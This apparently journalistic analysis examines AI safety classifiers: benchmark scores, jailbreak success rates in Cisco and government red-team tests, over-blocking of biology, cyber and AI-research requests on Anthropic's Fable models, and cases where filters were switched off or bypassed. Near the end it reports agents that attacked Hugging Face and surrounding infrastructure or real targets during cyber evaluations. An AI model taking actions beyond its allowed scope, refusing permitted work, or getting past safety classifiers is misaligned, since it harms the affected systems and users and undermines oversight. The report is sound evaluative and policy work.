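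Kang and colleagues found that the classifiers tended to miss harmful content more often than they flagged harmless content. Newer versions also did worse on some harms. Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of violations based on the EU's data protection law, but Llama Guard 4 caught 3%.

F1 scores from this test are easy to misread because about half the examples are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.67. Llama Guard 4 scored below that in every field except cybersecurity. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model scored between 0.46 and 0.52 in every field, about the same as random guessing.

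### Other languages, long texts and images

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that multilingual guard models such as PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard rely substantially on machine-translated English data. Such data may leave out insults and threats that exist only in the local language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces another guard model, also warns that a strong English score does not guarantee good results in other languages. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 performed worse in other languages than in English.

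Research on the main models' refusals is less consistent. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study in which models were about three times as likely to give harmful content in languages with little training data, even when users were not trying to get around the safeguards. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. These results do not show how a separate classifier would perform.

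Long text is a clearer weakness. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested whether 13 guard models could find a short harmful passage in a long, otherwise harmless document. They ran two of the models in both strict and loose modes, making 15 configurations. Average recall fell by about 50 percentage points as the text grew from roughly 250 words to 32,000. Llama Guard 4 dropped from 56% to 7%, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen, in strict mode, dropped from 88% to 33%. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-safeguard held up best, dropping from 84% to 69%.

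When harmful material filled the whole document, average recall fell by only 18 points. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute most of the problem to the small share of harmful text rather than to length. Checking long texts in pieces improved the average result for six models by 22%, but each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If a developer splits a 32,000-word text into 32 pieces and each check has an independent 1% false-positive rate, the classifier will wrongly flag 28% of harmless texts.

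AI agents make this problem more common because they work through many steps, reading files and web pages along the way. *TRACE* (2026) points out that guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which judge one turn at a time, can miss harm when the signs are spread over several turns.

### General-purpose models as classifiers

Some developers use an ordinary language model to judge messages instead of a guard model, and independent tests suggest that this can work well. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tests classifiers on text, images and audio and combines safety, usefulness and reliability into one score out of 100. MiMo-V2.5, a general-purpose model, came first with 91.9, and the best specialized guard model, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0. But MiMo-V2.5 has 311 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as OmniGuard, so using it to check every message would be costly. *Omni-UBench* also warns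 that a classifier can earn a high safety score by flagging too much.

Larger specialized models are not always better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 of them on 79,331 examples and reports the highest recall, 84%, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard model, which did better than the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. The comparison treats recall as the critical measure, which favors models that flag content readily.

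*BELLS-O* criticizes existing benchmarks for being "often vendor-biased" and omitting cost and delay. It evaluates 28 systems from 17 providers on detection, false positives, delay and cost. The systems include specialized guard models and general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Cisco's tests and the 88% figure

In July 2026, news outlets reported that Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, had tested how chatbots respond to questions about biological weapons. Cisco's researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five conversational turns, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The account came from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons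 instructions* (2026) dates to July 25.

The Next Web also reported that attacks on 15 models succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, and put the 88% in its headline. That range appears to come from a different test, because it matches the range in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report from May that covered general harms such as hate speech, profanity and specialized advice. The 88% is therefore not the rate at which chatbots helped with biological weapons. The Next Web doesn't give a separate success rate for the weapons questions or explain how useful the answers would have been to someone building a weapon.

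For the May report, Cisco sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and made 6,986 further attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. These are the results for six of the models.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks in conversation that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
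| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A model's resistance to single prompts did not reliably predict its resistance in conversation. Nova 2 Lite, for example, was among the weaker models on single prompts but the strongest in conversation. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of attacks on Grok in conversation.

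Conley and Chang caution that they measured the models themselves, not products with content filters and other controls. The developers' misuse classifiers may have been running on their APIs, but a classifier for weapons or cyberattacks would do little against profanity. Conley and Chang also chose to include prompts that tend to succeed, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. Conversations averaged about five attacks each, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher than the share of attacks that succeeded.

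Cisco had earlier tested eight open-weight models. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports attack success rates from 25.86% for a small Google Gemma model to 92.78% for Mistral Large 2. The most vulnerable closed model was almost as easy to attack as Mistral Large 2, but attacks succeeded less often on ten of the 15 closed models than on any of the open ones.

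### Government tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards

Government testers have attacked models that had their safety classifiers turned on. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both tested several versions of the company's constitutional classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

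The testers found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, some before release and some after. Anthropic fixed several of them individually, but it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would not have fixed the underlying weakness. The account comes from Anthropic and omits the number of successful attacks and the hours they took.

Anthropic gave the testers much more help than an ordinary attacker would have. They could practice on unprotected versions of the models, read internal documents about the safeguards and see the classifiers' scores as they worked. The UK institute had similar help from OpenAI when it found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. These results are strong evidence that well-informed experts can beat the best classifiers available, but weaker evidence about how often an amateur would succeed.

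No comparable government results are available for most other developers. The published failures therefore make Anthropic and OpenAI look worse than companies without such results, whose classifiers may be weaker.

### Why the scores do not fit on one scale

Llama Guard 3's score depends heavily on the test. *RSafe* (2025) cites an F1 of 0.939 for it on internal English tests. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.82 on cybersecurity and 0.14 on code generation.

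Much of the difference comes from policy. *CircleGuardBench*, from White Circle, which sells moderation tools, matches its harm categories to those of other classifiers. Its single violence category corresponds to three of Llama Guard's. Two classifiers can disagree about a violent joke and both be right if one's policy forbids it and the other's allows it. Policies also change over time. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on its 2022 moderation data, it adapted one of its current policies to account for later changes, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*.

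A guard model's results also depend heavily on its threshold for flagging content. On short texts, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-Gen caught 88% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless ones in strict mode, compared with 57% and 4% in loose mode. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which introduces a guard model for text and images, uses a separate threshold for each test set. This can raise the scores, but a company has to choose a threshold for its own traffic, usually without knowing in advance which content is harmful.

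Cisco's figures are also not comparable with the government results, because Cisco tested the main model without a product's content filters, whereas the institutes tried to get past the classifiers as well. A low score in Cisco's test may be a good reason to add a classifier, but it is not evidence that an existing one failed.

### Cost, errors and safer products

Cost is unlikely to stop many companies from using a classifier, since OpenAI's endpoint is free and hosted guard models are cheap. Delay is a bigger obstacle for products that stream their answers, but it matters less for products that check only the user's messages.

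False alarms are a more plausible reason for a company not to use a classifier. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged about 7% of short harmless texts. At that rate, it would raise nearly 6,000 false alarms a day on an assistant like Airbnb's, which handles 80,000 exchanges daily. The harmless texts came from safety benchmarks, which often include difficult cases, so the rate on ordinary messages is probably lower. Even at 1%, there would be 800 false alarms a day. A company could avoid annoying its users by only logging the flags, but then the classifier would block nothing. These benchmarks don't cover companies' reasons for using or not using a classifier, so this explanation remains a guess.

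A product with a classifier is also not necessarily safer than one without, because the choice of main model can matter as much as the filter. Suppose a company added a filter to the weakest model in Cisco's May test, and the filter caught 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. About 8.8% of all attacks would still succeed, more than the 7.9% that succeeded against Nova 2 Lite with no added filter.

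Testing the same model with its classifier on and off better measures what the classifier contributes. OpenAI did this with one cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that blocking stopped most attacks. Independent testers could run the same comparison on other products, but only if the developer switched the classifier off for them, as Anthropic did for the two governments.

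## What live traffic shows about blocks and false positives

Benchmarks use prompts that researchers chose, so they can't show how often a classifier interrupts people doing ordinary work. The companies that run the classifiers have this data but publish little of it. Anthropic has published the most, mainly about Fable 5 and its successors.

### Fallback rates on Fable

At the June 2026 launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, described the settings as "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline. In their December 2025 trial, Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic. The launch rate could be up to a hundred times that, though the trial counted exchanges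 rather than sessions and its rules covered far fewer subjects.

Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times since then.

| Date (2026) | Safeguards | Reported rate or change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 at launch | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | Early data |
| July 1 | New cyber classifier | More false alarms in coding and debugging, no figure | — |
| August 7 | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Tests across Anthropic's products |
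| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session | Claude Code, compared with Fable 5's previous safeguards |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | Early tests in three products, compared with Fable 5.1 |

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the November figure combines drops of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and 40% in biology blocks. If nearly all the blocks were in those two areas, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

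Only the June figure is an absolute rate. The later reductions can't be reliably multiplied together, because the tests covered different products. Multiplying them would leave 16% of the original cyber blocks after two cuts of 60%, and 9% of the biology blocks after cuts of 85% and 40%. The first cyber cut is also measured from safeguards that Anthropic had tightened in July by an unknown amount, so some of the September improvement may only have undone that tightening.

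### From a session rate to a user's experience

Suppose that every session has a 5% chance of a fallback and that sessions are independent. A person with 20 sessions then has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of seeing at least one. A rate that sounds low could therefore affect most regular users within a month.

Real sessions are not independent, because people tend to work on the same subjects from one day to the next. A virologist may trigger the classifier in most sessions and a novelist in almost none. Suppose a tenth of users have a 41% chance of a fallback in each session and the rest have a 1% chance. The average is still 5%, but only about 26% of users would see a fallback in 20 sessions. Nearly everyone in the first group would see one, and most would see several.

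Sessions also differ in length. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that a 5% fallback rate means something different for a short chat than for an eight-hour AI agent job. If a chat of five requests has a 5% chance of a fallback, each request has a chance of about 1%. An agent that makes 200 such requests would have an 87% chance of at least one fallback. Tech Jacks Solutions makes the related point that developers' sessions are not a random sample of all sessions.

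### The safety margin and the August change

Some of these fallbacks are deliberate, because Anthropic's classifiers block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin means the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests, and it also helps against jailbreaks. Suppose dangerous requests normally score 0.7 or more and a disguise lowers any score by 0.2. A dangerous request that would have scored 0.75 now scores 0.55. A classifier that blocks everything above 0.4 still stops it, but one that blocks only above 0.65 does not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that many jailbreaks are minor because they give users access to behavior within the margin but not to the harmful behavior beyond it.

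Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. At launch, the company blocked almost every biology query. For the August update, it described harmless uses in detail in the classifier's rules and asked internal and external experts for comments. Fable 5 could then answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

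The August update moved the boundary and made the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Moving the boundary alone would normally let more harmful requests through. Anthropic checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not publish how much of that content the classifier missed before or after the change.

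If the new version still catches everything the old one was right to block, at least 85% of the old biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic is now willing to let Fable answer. That share is high, but unsurprising for a classifier that blocked nearly all of biology.

Anthropic's use of "false positive" also varies. Its jailbreak framework counts any harmless request that the classifier blocks, including those in the margin. The Fable 5.1 system card counts only uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which seems to leave out harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Under the second definition, a company could report a low false-positive rate while blocking harmless requests from many users.

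### Complaints from biologists, programmers and AI researchers

Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 in Claude Code could fall back on the first turn, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. This is likely because the classifiers also read memory and files, so a greeting sent from a folder of epidemic models may look like a biology request.

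Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking had become a running joke by August. Some users also described sessions that stopped mid-task, which is a more serious problem than a weaker answer.

Programmers and security workers had more trouble with the July cyber classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the September reductions as a response to a major criticism from developers.

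AI researchers objected mainly to the secrecy of Fable 5's original limits on frontier AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that critics thought a tool should either do what they asked or tell them it wouldn't. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the model for his own work building models. He found the visible biology and cyber filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic didn't handle AI research the same way.

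Anthropic apologized when it made those limits visible. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. The programmer Simon Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development altogether. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected very little traffic, so the damage to trust had little to do with how often it was triggered.

### Evaluators who could not test the whole model

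The classifiers also interfered with capability tests of Fable 5. Independent evaluators had to decide whether to count a blocked question as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects their results.

Artificial Analysis recorded Fable 5 falling back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. It counted the Opus answers in Fable 5's first-place score, so that score partly reflects Opus's performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over.

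Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, published scores for Fable 5 both with fallback to Opus 4.8 and with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% without. Apart from chance variation between runs, the difference consists of questions that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least about 37% of the test. On Vals AI's overall index, which contains far less science, the two scores differed by only 0.22 points.

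These rates show how heavily the launch classifiers affected science questions, but they don't describe ordinary traffic, which includes few graduate science questions. A benchmark score for a filtered model also needs a date, because Anthropic can change the classifiers without changing the model's name. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because it did not want Anthropic to store its private questions for 30 days.

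The July classifier seems to have affected coding scores too. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports an overall drop of about ten points on one benchmark compared with June. Some users suspected Anthropic had weakened the model itself, but *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside tester found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

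In September, Anthropic published results for the same model tested as Fable 5.1, with its normal safeguards, and as Mythos 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. Anthropic says the safeguards likely lowered Fable's benchmark scores. The 5.1-point gap is a useful estimate of how much they reduce performance on programming tasks, but some of it may be chance, since Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model on a related science benchmark.

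### Friction at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has acknowledged the same problem but has not given a rate, even for GPT-5.6, with its tenfold increase in cyber blocking. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1* quotes OpenAI as expecting the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra "to create more friction than we ultimately intend". Kelly, whose employer sells controls for AI agents, advises companies to record which model each session used so they can tell when a provider's safeguards have changed.

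The evidence about Google is weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that a late-August update to the Gemini app made its filters much stricter. Users said it blocked fiction that mentioned blood and a question about converting a document to Markdown. The app's Google Play rating reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

Google does not appear to have confirmed any tightening, and its release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Some dates in the article are also inconsistent. A lower rating could reflect other changes in the update, and a refusal could come from the model's training instead of a classifier. Developers complained that Google's AI Studio erased answers even with the adjustable filters set to "Block none", but Google's fixed protections still apply at that setting. The complaints don't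 establish that Google changed a classifier, but they are a reason to ask it for its figures.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Classifiers for child sexual abuse material leave a different kind of public record, because companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. Anthropic submitted 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. (The categories Anthropic lists add up to 254 fewer than its total.)

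The classifier therefore accounted for about 13% of the reports, and hash matching would have missed that material. This is good evidence that the classifier runs on live traffic and that its flags have consequences. The evidence covers only uploads to Anthropic's own services, not Claude on other companies' clouds. Anthropic does not publish how many harmless images the classifier flagged or how many reports were mistaken.

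Anthropic's figures on banned accounts are even harder to use for estimating a classifier's false-positive rate, because Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons, including use from unsupported countries, and most banned users did not appeal. In the same six months, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals.

### Were the broad filters worth it?

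Critics argue that Fable's filters block legitimate science and make the product hard to trust. Anthropic replies that the alternative was to hold the model back for "weeks or months" while it improved the classifiers, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

The timing gives Anthropic's argument some support. The improved biology classifier arrived about two months after launch, and people in other fields could use Fable in the meantime, except during the suspension. Biologists who triggered the filter got an answer from Opus 4.8, which they would have been using if Anthropic had delayed the launch. They were worse off only if a narrower classifier would have been safe enough in June, or if an unexpected switch to Opus 4.8 ruined a long task.

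The argument is weaker for professional biologists, who have faced the restriction for much longer than two months. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, and biologists need approval to use Mythos. An earlier release also doesn't justify the hidden limits on AI research, since Anthropic could have made those visible from the start, as it did with the other limits.

Neither side has published the figures that would settle the dispute. Anthropic has not said what share of fallbacks involved harmless requests, how many harmful requests its classifiers missed, or how these rates differ between biologists, programmers and other users. It has not given an absolute session rate since June. The critics have mostly described individual cases without saying how many requests they made or how many went through. Outside experts could estimate the share of fallbacks that involved harmless requests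 by labeling a few hundred chosen at random, but only Anthropic can draw that sample. Estimating how many harmful requests the classifiers missed would take a much larger sample of the requests that got through, because so few of them would be harmful.

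## Cases in which classifiers were missing, switched off or evaded

Users notice when a classifier blocks a harmless request, but nobody complains when one isn't running, so the gap can last for months. The longest publicly known gap was at Anthropic, which has published more about its classifiers than any other company.

### Eleven months of unfiltered contractor traffic

Anthropic uses outside vendors to collect feedback from people who talk to its models and judge the answers. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons, until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. Anthropic disclosed this on August 14, 2026, in the August edition of its *Risk Report*, a periodic assessment of catastrophic risks from its models.

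The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models with the filters off. They generated around 133 million exchanges, or 2,660 each on average, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Vendors vetted these workers, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. It writes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

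The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic and meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they would have blocked. Logging can run without blocking, as it did in Anthropic's December 2025 trial. If logging had stayed on, reviewers could have seen the conversations the classifiers flagged as they happened.

Counting blocked exchanges might also have exposed the gap. Anthropic's first-generation classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic. At that rate, they would have blocked about 290 of the roughly 400,000 contractor exchanges the platforms handled each day. Contractors may ask different questions from ordinary users, but a week with no blocks on a busy platform should have made someone suspicious.

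#### What the review can rule out

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the workers had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have been dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse.

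This is more reassuring about the 62 transcripts than about the red-teaming ones. Red-teamers are paid to ask for dangerous information, so the job would be good cover for someone who wanted to misuse that information, and Anthropic names red-teaming as the role such a person could have taken. If 19 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in five. The review's reliability also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to mark.

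Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's reasoning that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But a worker with thousands of exchanges could have spread a project over many short conversations. Anthropic cites this kind of misuse to justify storing Fable customers' data for 30 days. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises a different objection, that one conversation could matter a great deal to someone stuck on a single step.

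#### The corrected risk rating

Anthropic had published an earlier edition, *Risk Report* (2026), in February, while the gap was still open. The report rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use Anthropic's models to make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users who were exempt from them. About 50,000 people were in effect exempt at the time, and Anthropic had not vetted them.

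The August edition acknowledges that the February assessment had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and raises the February rating to "low". Anthropic writes that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agrees that such unknown issues are the right thing to worry about.

Anthropic probably believed the February list described its system accurately. A company's statements about coverage can therefore be wrong even when it is trying to be accurate, and an outsider reading the list would have had no way to tell that it was wrong.

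A percentage would not have been very informative either. Suppose Claude models handled 100 billion exchanges over those eleven months, a number invented for illustration. Anthropic could then have reported that its classifiers covered 99.87% of traffic, while 50,000 people had a route with no classifier. That would be excellent coverage against ordinary abuse, but with weapons one determined person matters, so who can reach the other 0.13% is more important than its size.

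#### A stolen route to Mythos Preview

A second incident involved the same vendors. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data.

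Neither incident required a jailbreak. Mowshowitz comments that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had bypassed them entirely. Most of the published evidence on Anthropic's classifiers comes from bug bounties and red-teaming, which measure how hard it is to get through a classifier that is running and would not detect a route on which it is off.

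### Why the US government suspended access to Fable 5

In the best-known case, someone evaded classifiers that were running. On June 12, 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the directive to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

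The government's directive gave no details of the security concern, but by Anthropic's account it involved the classifiers. Anthropic said the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, described the flaws as minor and previously known. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product, and that applying that standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

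Later tests partly supported Anthropic's position. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The bypass therefore seems to have given attackers only what they could get elsewhere.

It was still a failure of the classifier, which Anthropic had designed to block exploit writing. Anthropic places the behavior within its safety margin of probably harmless requests, which is a reasonable description of the harm in this case. But a classifier that misses an easy exploit might also miss a hard one, and testing weaker models on the easy exploit can't show whether this classifier would.

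On June 26, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. Anthropic's launch page has notices of both the suspension and the return. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

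Anthropic's 2025 safety case relied on the company being able to retrain a classifier within hours and deploy it within days. In this case, 19 days passed between the suspension and the return. Much of that time was probably spent on negotiation rather than engineering, so the delay is not a fair measure of how fast Anthropic can fix a classifier. It does show that a bypass can have consequences for a company far beyond the work of repairing the classifier.

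The episode also led Anthropic to propose its severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it

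The Amazon technique would score low on the first. Neither the government nor the companies had an agreed scale of this kind in June.

### Misuse on models with weaker classifiers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes people who used the company's models to do harm or tried to. The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026 and cover seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biology. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and cautions that they are not typical.

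In the biology case described in most detail, Anthropic's systems blocked the request. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The proposed work would have altered the virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic acknowledges that such research could "certainly" lead to better vaccines and treatments, but notes that it could also make the virus more dangerous. Scientists routinely write grant applications, and the request alone doesn't prove that anyone wanted a weapon.

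Other work of this kind could have gone through on older models without any classifier failing. Anthropic had aimed the safeguards on models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly at novices, because it considered those models too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. Their classifiers were therefore largely not built to stop advanced virology. A company can have this kind of gap even if it runs a classifier on all its traffic.

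The cyber cases did involve successful attacks. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude throughout its operations and targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Criminals thought to be affiliated with the ShinyHunters extortion group stole data from many companies, and one used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other victims. Anthropic eventually disrupted the activity in each case.

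All the cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Opus 4.6, for instance, had no classifier to block cyberattacks. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and credits those models' safeguards with making such misuse much harder. This explanation is plausible, but Fable was public for only about two of the nine months covered. Attackers may also have stayed with cheaper models that already met their needs, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detected.

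### Tests run with the safeguards off

Developers sometimes switch classifiers off to test how well a model can hack, because the classifiers would block its answers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation that did not use OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards it had in production at the time would have prevented the incident.

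The claim is credible, since OpenAI's standard safeguards stop nearly all exploit writing. But they would also have stopped most of the evaluation, so it wasn't practical to leave them on. OpenAI hasn't published how the retrospective testing worked or how often the safeguards intervened.

In a follow-up test with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs. The safeguards were in observation-only mode, so they could record activity but not block it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained more heavily to respect restrictions, made no such attempts.

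The UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times in late July, using several models with internet access. According to the security blog post, the models took 19 actions against real targets across ten of the runs. Mythos 5, with its normal safeguards removed, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two.

These incidents are weak evidence about the protection ordinary customers get, because customers' traffic still went through the classifiers. They still matter for coverage because a model in a test can reach the same internet as a model in a product. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes two remedies. The company has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and it is building controls to keep its own employees from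 accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Those controls could also help with mistakes like the contractor flag, where an internal setting reached far more people than intended.

### Grok's edited photographs

The failure most visible to the public occurred in late December 2025 and early January 2026, when users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok posted many of the edited images publicly, in reply to the requests.

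xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but did not address the pictures themselves. In mid-January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. Reporters could still get sexualized images from the separate Grok app after that. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the UK's Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act.

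Weeks earlier, in November 2025, xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 had listed child sexual abuse material among the targets of its input filters. The card described a language model, but readers could easily have taken it to describe Grok in general. The order of the fixes suggests that the filters differed between X and the app as well.

It is unclear whether the image tool had no suitable output classifier, had one with a very permissive threshold, or had one that failed. Some of the permissiveness was deliberate, as xAI had offered a "spicy" setting for its image generator since the previous summer. Pictures of adults in swimwear may not have violated xAI's policy at first, in which case a working classifier would not have blocked them. For images of children, a missing or failed filter is the more likely explanation.

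### How many gaps go unreported

Outsiders helped expose several of these failures. A tip revealed the stolen API key, Amazon's researchers found the Fable bypass, and anyone on X could see Grok's pictures. Outsiders could not see the contractor gap, which became public because Anthropic chose to publish it.

The number of known gaps therefore depends on three things:

known gaps = actual gaps × share the company finds × share it discloses.

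A company that has two gaps and discloses both will have a worse public record than one that has ten, finds five and discloses none. Anthropic appears in most of the cases here, which could mean that its controls are worse than its competitors', that it looks harder for gaps, or that it publishes more. The Next Web notes that no rival has released anything comparable about its safeguards, and that Anthropic made its disclosure partly to prompt other developers to look for the same problem.

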